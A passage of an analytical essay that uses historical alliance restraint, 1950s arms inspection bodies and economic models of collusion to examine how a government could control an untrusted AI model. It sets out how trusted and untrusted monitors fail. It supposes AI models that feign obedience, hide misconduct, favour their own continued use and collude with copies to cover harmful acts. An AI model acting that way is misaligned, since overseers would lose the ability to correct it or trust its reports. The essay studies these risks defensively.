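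The main data were 792 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state faced an international crisis. Hwang counted a state's response as military if it relied mainly on using, threatening or displaying force. Challengers may leave well-protected states alone, in which case the crises that do happen are not a random sample. To account for this, Hwang ran a second analysis that first estimated which pairs of states would have a crisis in a given year, and then how they would respond. It used 169,916 observations, of which 651 involved a crisis.

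| State's alliances | Predicted chance of a military response (95% interval) | With the correction for selection (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence pact | 0.608 (0.513–0.697) | 0.561 (0.456–0.662) |
| Defence pact, but no major-power ally | 0.535 (0.439–0.629) | 0.501 (0.396–0.606) |
| Defence pact with a major power | 0.464 (0.367–0.564) | 0.398 (0.292–0.512) |

Both sets of estimates fall in the order Hwang expected, but the intervals overlap considerably, and Hwang acknowledged that the simpler models did not substantially support the hypothesis. In those models, a major-power ally had a clear effect only when Hwang left out whether the state had any defence pact. When Hwang included the pact, or looked only at the 504 cases with one, the extra effect of a major power was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect returned when Hwang corrected for selection, but among states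 with pacts it met only a lenient standard of statistical significance.

When Hwang split the data by period, a major-power ally had a clear restraining effect only between 1946 and 1990, not between 1918 and 1945 or after the Cold War. Hwang argues that most states in the Cold War had to choose one of two blocs and could not easily find another protector, which fits the idea that leverage comes from a lack of alternatives. But the earlier period had only 88 crisis observations and the later one 63, against 277 for the Cold War, so Hwang could easily have missed an effect in either.

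There are other reasons for caution. Hwang's middle group includes major powers with defence pacts of their own, and these powers may respond to crises differently for reasons that have little to do with restraint, though Hwang's control for relative strength should remove some of this difference. The data also record whether a state had an ally, but not whether the ally told it to hold back. A state might avoid force simply because its ally's protection made it feel safe.

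Individual cases can show an ally objecting. In November 2010, North Korea fired about 170 shells at Yeonpyeong Island, and South Korea prepared a massive retaliation. According to Hwang, the United States objected strongly and persuaded South Korea to moderate its response.

The statistics make it plausible that a partner's dependence on an ally helps the ally restrain it, but they are weak evidence for the size of the effect. They give little reason to expect the same effect where the partner can get support elsewhere.

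### When support makes an ally bolder

Expecting help in a war can also make an ally more willing to fight one, just as good insurance can make drivers less careful. Economists call this moral hazard. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) makes this comparison between alliances and insurance.

The argument rests on a formal model and includes no statistical test. In the model, two countries agree in advance how much each will help the other in a war. A challenger then decides whether to threaten one of them, and the threatened country decides whether to fight. More help makes the threatened country more willing to fight, but how this affects the chance of war depends on the challenger.

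Suppose the challenger wants 60 per cent of what a country holds and would have a 40 per cent chance of winning everything in a war. The country keeps 0.4 if it gives in and can expect 0.6 minus the damage from war if it fights, so it fights if the damage is below 0.2. If the damage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the country will fight 20 per cent of the time. A promise of help worth 0.3 raises this to 50 per cent, and help worth 0.8 makes it fight whatever the damage.

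If the challenger would suffer losses of 0.5 in a war, its net payoff from fighting is −0.1. It will still make the threat when the country has a 50 per cent chance of fighting, because it gains 0.6 whenever the country gives in. The moderate promise therefore raises the chance of war from 20 to 50 per cent. With the larger promise, the challenger knows that a threat would lead to war, so it makes no threat and the ally never has to fulfil its promise.

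If the war would cost the challenger only 0.3, however, the challenger would gain from fighting even a country that was certain to resist. The larger promise would then make war certain. Benson and colleagues showed that the two countries would not form an alliance if no amount of support could deter the challenger from threatening either of them.

The two models can be reconciled because they differ in when the ally commits its help. In the model by Fang and colleagues, the ally decides whether to help after hearing the demand. Benson and colleagues have the allies settle the amount of help beforehand, so neither can withhold it later. An ally that wants to restrain its partner therefore needs to keep its help conditional until the crisis comes, which Germany failed to do in July 1914.

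### Germany and Austria-Hungary in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Many leaders in Vienna wanted a war with Serbia. Such a war might bring in Russia, and then Germany as Austria-Hungary's ally.

The German ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, at first advised against hasty steps. Mombauer (2018) recounts in *July Crisis 1914* that Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote angrily on the ambassador's report, "Who authorized him to act that way?" Tschirschky stopped urging caution. On 5 July Wilhelm promised Austria-Hungary full support, even if its action against Serbia led to war with Russia. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg confirmed this promise, known to historians as the "blank cheque", the next day.

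*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, first published in 1969) draws on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant, who recorded the chancellor's reasons. Bethmann spoke of an "old dilemma". If Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, the Austrians would say Germany had pushed them into it, and if Germany discouraged them, they would say it had left them in the lurch. He feared that they would then turn to the Western powers and Germany would lose its "last important ally". He had urged moderation on Vienna during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, which had strained the alliance.

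Bethmann's dilemma resembles the one in Snyder's account of entrapment and abandonment, but fear of losing an ally does not fully explain what Germany did. According to Mombauer, German leaders also saw a chance to break up the group of powers that seemed to encircle them, before Russia grew too strong to fight. A crisis in the Balkans suited them because Austria-Hungary was certain to take part. On 26 July Germany refused to press Vienna to accept British proposals for mediation. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, treats this as a sign that Berlin was using the crisis to pursue its own policies as much as Vienna was.

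For most of July, Germany pressed its ally, Austria-Hungary, to act faster. Bethmann seriously tried to hold it back only in the last days of the month, after British intervention had become more likely. He wanted Austria-Hungary to stop once it had occupied Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and then negotiate. His message, which Jarausch quotes, assured Vienna that Germany would fulfil its obligations as an ally, but said it would not let Vienna draw it into a world war without considering Germany's proposals.

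According to Martel's *The month that changed the world* (2014), Count Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, was "pale and silent" as Tschirschky delivered the message on 30 July. Berchtold then told the Russians that he was ready to talk, but warned them that he would not give way on any of the demands on Serbia. Later that day Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged the Austrians to mobilise fully against Russia and promised that Germany was with them "unconditionally".

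Moltke had no authority to send this telegram, which Jarausch thought ended the last hope of moderation. That may overstate its effect, because Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia and Russia ordered general mobilisation the same afternoon. But the Austrians now had a general's promise that conflicted with the chancellor's warning, and Pressman thought this kind of division made restraint fail.

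The model by Fang and colleagues concerns a state that faces a demand. Austria-Hungary was making one, but its choice between settling and fighting was similar enough for the model to be useful. Suppose the target in the earlier example believes its ally will fight beside it and forgive it whatever it does. Its chance of winning if it fights against the ally's advice is then 0.7 instead of 0.4, and *k* is 0. The largest demand it will accept on the ally's advice falls from 0.85 to 0.4. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that the ally will leave, that limit rises only to 0.49.

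Austria-Hungary could hardly fight Russia alone, so it probably needed Germany more than Germany needed it. This should have given Germany a great deal of leverage. But Germany's leaders were so worried about losing their ally that a threat to leave would have been hard to believe, and Bethmann's warning did not include one. A state that needs its partner can still threaten to leave, but it has to convince the partner that it could manage alone before it promises its support.

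### What an AI model would have to lose

For an AI model, *k* would be whatever the model loses if the government stops using it. The difference between *q* and *p* would be how much the government's networks, data and computing power add to the model's chance of achieving its aims. If *k* and that difference were both zero, the government would have no leverage.

The government does not know whether the model values continued use. A model that consistently favours some distant outcome might do better by staying in service, where it would have more chances to bring that outcome about. A model that favours only finishing its present task would have no reason to favour continued use. Developers might train a model to act as if it valued continued use. The government could then threaten to stop using it, but the model would also have a reason to hide misconduct.

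Leverage also depends on who can find a replacement. The government can credibly threaten to drop the model if another could take over the work within days. Several developers sell capable models, but the government may have built its software and procedures around one of them, and a replacement from a similar training process might have similar faults. The model may also have alternatives, since a company can run many copies of it for other customers, and losing one government might make little difference to the outcomes it favours. A small state in the Cold War was in a weaker position because it could not easily find another protector.

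A partner that only pretends to obey is a more serious problem. In the three-player model, the ally can see whether the target has conceded, and in 1914 Germany could have seen whether the Austro-Hungarian army stopped at Belgrade. A government sees only the part of an AI model's work that it checks. If it would notice only one act of disobedience in five, its threat is as weak as if it had only a one in five chance of carrying it out. In the worked example, the most the partner will concede again falls from 0.85 to 0.49. This kind of leverage therefore depends on good monitoring and cannot replace it.

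War could also reverse the dependence. When the government first accepts the model, it can still manage without the model's help. After a year of fighting, its officers may be out of practice at planning operations themselves, and the enemy may be using a similar model. Giving up the model would then hurt the government at once, and the government would be in much the same position as Bethmann. A government that is losing may also be more willing to gamble.

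War can strengthen the stronger party's hold over its partner. South Korea would have needed American supplies even more if fighting had resumed, because it had enough for only a few days. The Americans controlled the ammunition that South Korea would have run short of, whereas a government using an AI model would be short of the skill that the model itself provides. The government could limit this dependence by keeping a second supplier and having its staff regularly plan operations without the model, although both would take time and people that it might want for the war.

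### Restraint without the model's consent

Most of these doubts matter less if the safeguards work without the model's cooperation, as researchers intend. The safeguards limit what the model can do, just as rationing Rhee's ammunition limited what he could do. Pretence remains a problem because the monitor still has to detect harmful actions, but the government no longer relies on the model to obey.

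The safeguards still need the consent of the people who operate them. Suppose the monitor flags part of a cyber operation on the night before an offensive, and the officer on duty has the authority to stop the operation. If the army has no other plan, stopping it may mean cancelling the offensive, and the officer's superiors will want a reason to let it through. This can happen without the model threatening anyone. Similarly, in 1914 Bethmann chose not to restrain Austria-Hungary while there was still time, partly because he feared losing it as an ally.

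The government could reduce this pressure by having its own staff prepare a slower plan for any operation that had to go ahead. An officer who stopped the model's plan could then offer the commander the staff's plan instead.

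## A trusted overseer weaker than the party it watches

Somebody has to notice that the model's plan is dangerous before an officer can stop it and offer a slower one. In trusted monitoring, the watchers are usually less capable than the model they watch, but in most cases where one ally has successfully restrained another, the restraining ally was stronger, as the United States was with South Korea.

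The reversal is only partial, because strength can mean power or skill. The monitor has less skill than the model, but the government behind the monitor has power over the model because it decides which networks the model can reach. A less skilled overseer might compensate through access to what the other party does, the right to stop an action before it takes effect, and control of supplies the other party needs. Two inspection bodies of the 1950s, both tiny compared with the armies they watched, differed greatly in how much of each they had.

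### Twenty experts and a rearmed Germany

By 1954 the Western allies wanted West German troops to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, but many people, especially in France, feared a new German army. Under agreements signed in Paris that October, West Germany joined NATO and placed its main land and air forces under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe. It also joined Western European Union (WEU), a smaller alliance with Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The WEU agreement capped West German forces, and any increase needed the consent of all seven members. The notes to the published text, *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (UK Treaty Series, 1955), give the cap as 12 divisions and about 1,350 aircraft.

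West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It also gave up making guided missiles, large warships and strategic bombers. The WEU's Council could relax this second list by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and the NATO commander recommended it. A new Agency for the Control of Armaments would check that West Germany kept these promises, and would also check every member's stocks of heavier weapons on the European mainland.

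The agency's inspectors had a formal right to "free access on demand" to factories and depots, and were to carry out tests at irregular intervals instead of routine visits. But they could not inspect anything in Britain, or forces and depots under NATO's authority, which NATO inspected itself. They also had no right to stop production. If they found a banned weapon, they had to tell the Council, which could ask for an explanation and then take measures under a procedure that the members had not yet agreed on.

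In practice the inspectors saw less than the treaty allowed. *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (1971), an information note by the Agency for the Control of Armaments about its own work, puts the agency's staff at about 50, some 20 of them experts. The agency had made about 850 on-site checks in 15 years, fewer than 60 a year. Three experts usually went, and in most cases one was a national of the country they were visiting. They compared the depot's books with the government's annual declaration, then counted the weapons or a sample of them. They always told the national authorities beforehand.

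Inspectors gave advance notice for a legal reason, which Vice-Admiral Hughes Hallett, who reported on the agency for the WEU's parliamentary assembly, explained to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1959). WEU members had signed a convention to protect private firms against abuses by inspectors, but none had ratified it. Until they did, inspectors could enter a factory only if the government and the firm agreed, which meant warning them. France and Italy had still not ratified it more than three years later (Hansard, 1963), and the convention was not in force when the agency wrote its note in 1971.

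The inspectors also adapted to the people they inspected. CVCE's *Armaments control*, a Luxembourg archive's guide to the agency's papers, summarises a report on French factories in 1958. The inspectors wrote that relations had been very friendly, but only because they had accepted the limits that the French authorities set. By 1975 the agency evidently valued its hosts' cooperation more than surprise. After inspectors visited two French aerospace sites that year with less than 24 hours' warning, the head of the inspection division thought such short notice should be avoided, because the sites had not had time to prepare their production figures properly.

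The case of nuclear weapons is the closest parallel to the problem of trusted monitoring, because the inspectors lacked expertise as well as access. France refused to let them see its nuclear weapons, and Britain claimed that its depots on the European mainland were a matter for NATO. The agency had no nuclear expert. France opposed hiring one in 1959, though every other member was in favour, and the post was still empty in 1967. That year the agency reported that it had been unable to carry out any nuclear checks.

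The agency did better where the task was simple. Inspectors could count tanks without knowing how to design them, and the treaty required the agency to inspect finished weapons and their components, not manufacturing processes. The inspectors also compared each government's declaration with NATO's annual review, American and Canadian figures on military aid, and the press. Around 1970 they found that France had failed to declare some Mirage aircraft built for Israel and Argentina.

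A weak monitor can check an AI model's work in a similar way. It can detect whether the model contacted an unauthorized network, even if it cannot follow the model's code. It is much worse at judging whether a long program contains a deliberate flaw. Ministers would therefore do well to set limits that a simple check can enforce, and to keep the model away from work where only an expert could see the harm.

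### Fuel and warheads

Control of supplies achieved some of what the inspectors could not. Later in the same debate in Hansard (1959), Robert Allan, a junior Foreign Office minister, replied to Hughes Hallett that West Germany could get nuclear fuel only from Britain, the United States or Euratom, the European atomic energy body, and that each supplier could inspect how it was used. West German units were receiving missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but the warheads stayed under the personal control of the NATO commander. None of these controls required the agency to understand nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI monitor's weakness would matter less if the model it watches had no credentials for the most dangerous systems and a person had to supply them for each operation.

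Allan was less convincing about weapons made abroad. West Germany's promise not to make nuclear weapons covered only its own territory, and William Warbey, an opposition member, pointed out that the country could make them with France on French soil. Allan said the agency would notice if France made more than it was allowed. But the agency never got to inspect French nuclear weapons. *Arms control*, Raflik's short history of the agency, describes secret agreements of 1957 on military cooperation between France and West Germany, and then with Italy. The first covered atomic programmes, and the French defence minister suggested that German researchers come to work in France. The WEU learned of the three-country agreement only afterwards. A limit on where a party may do something is weak if the party can do it elsewhere, and software is easier to move than a weapons factory.

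The agency reported no banned production in West Germany. Raflik credits the agency with helping to restore trust between France and West Germany, and finds that most of its disputes arose from rivalry between France and Britain. West Germany rearmed slowly, reaching its 12 divisions only at the end of 1963. The Council had relaxed West Germany's limits three times by the end of 1959, for anti-tank missiles, for a training ship, and for proximity fuses and anti-aircraft missiles.

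This is a good record, but it is little evidence of how the agency would have coped with a determined cheat. In its own note, the agency called cooperation the first condition of success and doubted that any arms agreement could work without some trust. A government using a suspect model cannot assume it will have that cooperation or trust.

### Inspectors who needed permission

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea had to work without such trust. It was set up under an armistice between enemies to check that neither side built up its forces after July 1953. According to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, the UN Command had wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. The North refused and proposed that neutral countries inspect a few agreed ports of entry.

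The armistice, *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953, "The World and Japan" Database), let each side replace worn-out weapons one for one, but only through five named places in its territory. Inspection teams were stationed at all ten places, and ten mobile teams could investigate reported violations elsewhere. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission had no chairman to break a tie, so either pair could block an inquiry.

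North Korea controlled what the inspectors saw. According to *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006), which draws on Swiss and Swedish accounts, teams in the North had to give two hours' notice, could check only the shipments that North Korea announced, and could not see original documents. At the border town of Manpo they inspected about four trains a week. The contents always matched the declarations exactly, but this proved little because North Korea had chosen both the trains and the figures. The head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, inspected the railway station at another border post and saw many boxes of apples. He thought each side would need about a hundred inspection sites instead of five.

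In October 1953 the UN Command alleged that North Korea had brought in fighter aircraft in crates. After a delay, a team reached the airfield. According to a British government answer in Hansard, the team saw many new combat aircraft, but Jonsson notes that it found no crates. The aircraft might have been there since before the armistice. The Swiss member asked for the flight log, which could have settled the matter, but the base commander refused. The commission could not agree on a report.

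By the end of February 1954, the UN Command had officially reported bringing in 2,434 combat aircraft and 8,189 weapons. The other side had reported no aircraft and one weapon, although the British government thought the Chinese army in Korea was at least as large as the UN force. Even an unskilled inspector could see that something was wrong with those figures, but could not do anything about it.

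Jonsson found that inspectors in the South faced similar restrictions from April 1954, and the South Korean government was openly hostile to them. The progress report that Staats passed on shows that by the end of that year American officials wanted the teams out of South Korea and were prepared to act alone. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the inspections in the South. It called this a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken, according to the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Editorial Note*. The teams in the North left too. A year later the UN Command also suspended the ban on bringing in new weapons.

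The American scholar Fred Iklé, whom Jonsson quotes, called the commission "worse than useless" in American eyes, because it could not stop the North's build-up but held back the American response. His account leaves out the restrictions in the South, and the commission later had some value as a channel between the two sides. But Iklé was right that a weak monitor can do harm if it slows those who respect it and misses what it is meant to catch.

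A government has one large advantage over these inspectors, which is that it can read the record of what a model did without the model's consent, provided the record is complete and the model cannot alter it. If the monitor saw only the model's own account of its work, it would be like inspectors who could check only the trains they were told about. The government might still need the company's consent. If the model ran on the company's computers, the government would see only what the company was willing to show it, so ministers should settle the terms of access before they accept the model.

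### How much review people can do

Neither inspection body could halt anything. This was tolerable for the WEU agency because an arms factory takes years to build, so a report to the Council could still arrive in time. A cyber operation can take effect in seconds, so someone has to be able to hold it first, much as operational control let the UN commander withhold an order to South Korean troops. Holding actions for review takes time, however.

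Suppose the model takes 10,000 actions a day, such as running a search or changing a file. The trusted monitor clears most of them and flags 2 per cent for a person to look at, and each review takes six minutes. Then the war speeds up and the model works at five times the tempo:

| | Ordinary tempo | Five times the tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged for review (2%) | 200 | 1,000 |
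| Review time at six minutes each | 20 hours | 100 hours |

If the ministry has 40 hours of reviewers' time a day, it can review 400 cases. That is twice what it needs at the ordinary tempo but 600 cases a day too few at the faster tempo, when it has to choose what to give up.

The ministry could let flagged actions wait, but after a week the queue would hold 4,200 cases, and a newly flagged action would wait more than ten days. It could also hire more reviewers. If one person can do five hours of careful review a day, the ministry needs 20 reviewers and has 8. The new reviewers would have to understand the model's work, and an army at war also needs such people for other jobs.

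Or the ministry could review only 400 of the 1,000 flagged actions, or 0.8 per cent of all actions, and let the other 600 through. If one flagged action is harmful and the ministry picks cases at random, reviewers have a 40 per cent chance of even seeing it. If the monitor ranked the cases by how suspicious they were and put the harmful one in the top 400 nine times out of ten, the chance would rise to 90 per cent. But the ministry would then rely on the monitor's judgement about cases the monitor could not settle.

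A fourth choice is to review every case more briefly, as the Israeli army reportedly did with targets in Gaza. Forty hours spread over 1,000 cases leaves 2.4 minutes for each. This is probably the most tempting option because the records would still show that a person had approved every case.

Ministers immediately notice the delays and hiring that the safeguard requires. Skipping or rushing reviews makes it less effective, but that may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

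### Whether faster checks remove the limit

An obvious objection is that software can do the reviewing. An automated check takes seconds and can run on as many computers as the ministry can afford. If a better monitor flagged 0.4 per cent of actions instead of 2 per cent, the faster tempo would produce 200 cases a day, and people would again need only 20 hours to review them. This is a good answer for routine actions, and if a ministry insisted on human review of everything, its officers would soon bypass the reviews.

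The remaining cases, though, are the doubtful ones, which still need judgement. A reviewer might have to decide whether an enemy network also serves a hospital, or whether an odd step in the model's work was a mistake or deliberate. These cases may well take longer than six minutes. At 30 minutes each, 200 of them would take 100 hours, and the ministry would have gained nothing.

If the monitor began flagging fewer actions, its operators would also need to know why. The daily totals would not show whether it had become better at recognising harmless actions or someone had told it to be less strict. The operators could check by reviewing one in every 500 of the actions it cleared, or about 100 cases and 10 hours of work a day. If 1 per cent of the cleared actions should have been flagged, a day's sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one action in the whole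 day was harmful, the chance of finding it would be 1 in 500. Sampling can show that a monitor has become too lenient, but it is a poor defence against a model that rarely misbehaves.

A better way to save time is to hold only irreversible actions for review. If 300 of the 1,000 flagged actions were irreversible, people could review them all in 30 hours at six minutes each. The rest could go ahead, and reviewers could check some of them afterwards. The ministry would have to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible, because almost any action can seem reversible under pressure.

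Faster checks therefore raise the limit without removing it. They also help less as the model improves, because a weaker monitor will struggle to judge more of the model's work. The ministry could switch to a more capable monitor, but it probably could not verify the aims of the models best able to judge such work either.

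## Setting one distrusted party to watch another

When the work is too difficult for any trusted model to judge, the government can use untrusted monitoring, in which one untrusted model watches another. The monitor can understand the plan, but it might cover for the model it is watching.

States have faced a similar problem when they depended on two unreliable partners at once, as the United States did in Asia in the 1950s and Germany did in the 1880s. Neither case matches untrusted monitoring exactly. Washington, for example, never relied on Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader in Taiwan, to report on Rhee. Economists have studied the watcher's position more directly.

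### Separate treaties in Asia

In Europe the United States joined one large alliance, NATO. In Asia it made separate treaties with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, often called "hub and spokes" because each ally was tied to Washington and hardly at all to the others. In *Powerplay*, Cha (2009) argued that the Truman and Eisenhower administrations preferred this arrangement because it gave them more control. Rhee of South Korea and Chiang of Taiwan were "rogue allies" who might start wars to strengthen their position at home and draw the Americans in.

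The political scientist Victor Cha explained the reasoning in a talk about his later book, printed as Cha and Myers's *Powerplay*. A state that fears entrapment would normally keep its distance, but American officials felt they could not. They believed in the domino theory, which held that if one small country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, so they thought the United States would have to rescue Rhee or Chiang if either got into trouble. It therefore tied both men closely to itself, made them dependent on its aid and adjusted that aid when they looked dangerous. Eisenhower, for example, held back a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma who were raiding China. A regional pact would have put such decisions to "a committee vote". Rhee, Chiang and President Quirino of the Philippines all proposed an Asian NATO at various times, but Washington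 showed little enthusiasm.

In Cha's account, Washington feared Chiang and Rhee separately. Eisenhower worried that Chiang wanted to pull the United States into a nuclear war with China, and Rhee had tried to wreck the armistice talks in 1953 by releasing about 27,000 prisoners of war overnight. Cha did not describe a fear that the two would conspire, though one would have been plausible, because a new war in Korea would have tied down Chinese troops and might have given Chiang his chance to land on the mainland. The worry he described about a pact was that it would dilute American control. His case is therefore better evidence for managing partners one at a time than for preventing collusion between them.

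His explanation is also disputed. Thomas Wilkins, who reviewed the book in Pacific Affairs, thought Washington had wanted a regional pact, failed to get one because the likely members quarrelled, and only later discovered that separate treaties gave it more control. He cited an August 1952 policy paper under which the United States should encourage collective security arrangements in the Pacific and join them where desirable. The United States and South Korea described their treaty, in its text, as a step taken "pending the development of a more comprehensive and effective system".

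Cha used to teach other explanations, and still gives them some weight. Asia's allies were scattered across islands and a mainland, they traded little with one another, and China complicated the contest between the two superpowers. American planners also found it harder to imagine sitting down with Asians as equals than with the British or French. Australia and New Zealand still feared Japan and did not want to join a pact with it. Francis Sempa, reviewing *Powerplay* in the Asian Review of Books, suggests there may be little to explain, because alliances between two countries are the historical norm and NATO is the exception.

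Wilkins's evidence counts strongly against the idea that Washington disliked regional pacts on principle. In 1954 Washington helped to found SEATO, a pact for South-East Asia. But neither Rhee's South Korea nor Chiang's Taiwan joined it, and the 1952 paper predates both their treaties with Washington. Control seems a better explanation for Korea and Taiwan than for the whole region. Whatever its original motive, Washington used the separate treaties for control, as the terms it agreed with both governments show.

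A government with two suspect models could copy the arrangement by connecting each model to its own staff but not to the other model. The models would be less useful as a pair because they could not exchange work. Cha thinks the Asian allies similarly had little reason to build ties among themselves, because each got what it wanted from Washington.

### Bismarck's two treaties

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor until 1890, worried about other powers combining. In an 1877 memorandum, he wrote that if any two of Russia, Austria-Hungary and France became close, the third could put painful pressure on Germany. Austria-Hungary and Russia were also rivals in the Balkans, and a war between them would have forced Germany to choose a side.

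Bismarck tried to restrain Austria-Hungary and Russia by making treaties with both. Under a secret alliance of 1879, Germany and Austria-Hungary would fight together if Russia attacked either of them. In 1881 all three empires promised to stay neutral if one of them fought a fourth power, but that agreement lapsed in 1887 after Austria-Hungary and Russia quarrelled over Bulgaria. Bismarck replaced it with the Reinsurance Treaty, a secret agreement with Russia alone. Germany would stay neutral if Austria-Hungary attacked Russia, and Russia would stay neutral if France attacked Germany.

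The two remaining treaties gave each rival a reason not to start a war. If Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, it would have to fight Germany too, and if Austria-Hungary attacked Russia, it would fight without German help. As long as their rivalry stayed short of war, it also made them unlikely to combine against Germany.

The arrangement lasted only three years. Wilhelm II forced Bismarck out in March 1890, and the Reinsurance Treaty came up for renewal that June. Russia wanted to renew it, but the new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, refused, partly because his advisers thought it went against the spirit of the Austrian alliance and would do great harm if it leaked.

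Russia could turn to France, and Bismarck had made this more likely in 1887 when he stopped Germany's central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans. Russia began to borrow in Paris instead. France and Russia had a military alliance by early 1894, though they might have made one even if Caprivi had renewed Germany's treaty with Russia. This left Germany relying heavily on Austria-Hungary, which helps to explain why Bethmann was so afraid of losing it in 1914.

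Bismarck's system relied on a conflict of interest that already existed, and a government choosing a watcher for its model would similarly want one whose interests already conflicted with the model's. The system also relied on Bismarck's ability to keep two awkward promises compatible, and on neither partner finding a better ally elsewhere.

### What it takes to keep a watcher honest

Bismarck could see for himself whether Russia had attacked, but in untrusted monitoring the government relies on one distrusted party's report about another, much as an owner relies on a foreman. Tirole (1985) analysed this arrangement in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, with examples ranging from a defence ministry supervising a contractor to a colonel commanding a regiment. A fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest if he cannot make secret deals with the people below him, because he gains nothing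 by lying. If he can make such deals, he may do better by keeping quiet about what he sees.

The payment is often a favour rather than money. Tirole cited studies by the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a state tobacco monopoly and an accounting office usually sided with their workers and told managers little.

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) summarises a formal model that Tirole published in 1986. An owner hires a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether conditions are good or bad. When they are good, the worker can slack off and blame the low output on bad conditions, so the owner has to pay extra for full effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions are good, which would save the owner this extra pay if reported. The supervisor can hide the proof but cannot forge it, and the worker will pay to keep it hidden.

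Suppose the watched party gains *R* if the watcher keeps quiet, a share λ of that gain can reach the watcher as a bribe, and the owner offers the watcher a reward *r* for reporting. The watcher reports honestly if *r* ≥ λ*R*.

Suppose the watcher's silence is worth 100 to the watched party (*R* = 100), and the watcher receives 60% of what the watched party spends on a bribe (λ = 0.6). If the reward for reporting is 50, the watched party can match it by spending about 83, which leaves up to 17 for the two to share. If the reward is 60, matching it would take the full 100, so the watched party has no reason to offer a bribe. If the reward is 70, matching it would take about 117, which is more than the silence is worth.

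The share λ is below 1 because the parties to a secret deal risk punishment, and because a favour may be worth less to the watcher than what the giver gives up to provide it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) includes the cost of such deals in a model of a regulator and the firm it regulates. If the firm has to spend $1.67 to give the regulator a dollar's worth of benefit, λ is 1/1.67, or about 0.6.

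They found that organisations respond to the danger of collusion by reducing the stakes. If *R* fell to 50 in the example, a reward of 30 would be enough. The danger is familiar in military purchasing. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US assistant secretary of defence, who warned that officers who controlled contractors too firmly might hurt their chances of an industry job after retirement.

Punishment can replace part of a reward. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models a monitor that loses its wage if its employer discovers a false report. If the government discovers one false report in four, and the watcher then loses something worth 80, the watcher expects to lose 20 by lying. In the first example, a reward of 40 would then be enough instead of 60.

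Ortner and Chassang also show that keeping the watcher's incentives secret from the watched party can help. Suppose that being reported would cost the watched party 100 and λ is again 0.6. If it knows the watcher's reward is 30, it can buy silence for 50. Now suppose the government picks the reward at random between 0 and 60 and tells only the watcher. The average reward is still 30 and the best bribe to offer is still 50, but the watcher turns it down half the time. The watched party can then expect to lose 75, the average of 50 and 100, so misconduct that would bring it 60 is no longer worthwhile.

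In the simplest case, random incentives cut the cost of deterrence by more than half under plausible assumptions. But if monitors already vary in how reluctant they are to take bribes, and the watched party cannot tell which are which, adding more secrecy can make things worse. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) describes a scheme that prevents collusion completely in its model. The designer sets payments to both parties and tells only the supervisor what they will be, so the two cannot agree on a deal, much as buyers who cannot judge a used car may refuse to buy one. This works only if the designer controls what both parties receive and both care about it.

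### Whether the rule applies to AI models

For an AI model, *R* is how much a harmful act would advance its aims if the watcher let it through. The rule assumes that the watcher and the party it watches have separate interests, that deals between them are hard to make, and that the watcher values its reward. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems, and copies of one model may not have separate interests.

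Tirole's supervisor does not care whether the worker's slacking goes unpunished, and hides it only if bribed. If two copies of a model favour the same distant outcome, the copy that watches gains directly from the other's harmful act. In the example, it would give up 100 by reporting, so a reward of 60 would be too small even if bribery were impossible. Making side deals harder would not help, because the copies would not need them.

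Copies of a model do not necessarily have a common interest. Two soldiers with identical characters may each want the only promotion available. Similarly, a model that favours finishing its current task might report a copy's misconduct if its task was to find misconduct. The government cannot tell whether two models' aims would lead them to cooperate just from knowing that they are copies, so it would be safer to assume that they might.

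Copies can also fail as watchers without colluding, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two watchers each miss one harmful act in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one act in a hundred. If the second misses half of the acts that the first misses, both will miss one in twenty. If the second is a copy that misses exactly the same acts, it adds nothing. Using models from different companies should help, though similar training may have left them with similar faults.

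It is less clear how hard it would be for models to make a side deal. A model has no bank account and may keep no memory once a task ends, so it would struggle to promise a favour and deliver it later. But a copy may be able to predict what another copy will do without communicating with it. An instruction is also not enough to keep models apart, as OpenAI found when its agents communicated between runs it had meant to separate.

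The watcher's reward may be the weakest point, because a model trained to report misconduct may not value any reward for doing so. If it does not, *r* is 0 whatever the government offers, and the random schemes would fail too. Tirole's model includes a similar human case, in which the supervisor is so afraid of risk that the owner cannot use a varying reward. The owner then removes the worker's gain from concealment and accepts lower output.

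For a government, this means limiting what a harmful act could achieve, mainly by restricting the model's access. Measures against collusion have three other purposes: to keep the watcher's interests separate from those of the model it watches, to stop the two from coordinating, and to let people notice when the watcher has withheld something. Mookherjee describes an economic version of the third, in which outside auditors check the reports of inside auditors who may be colluding with the staff.

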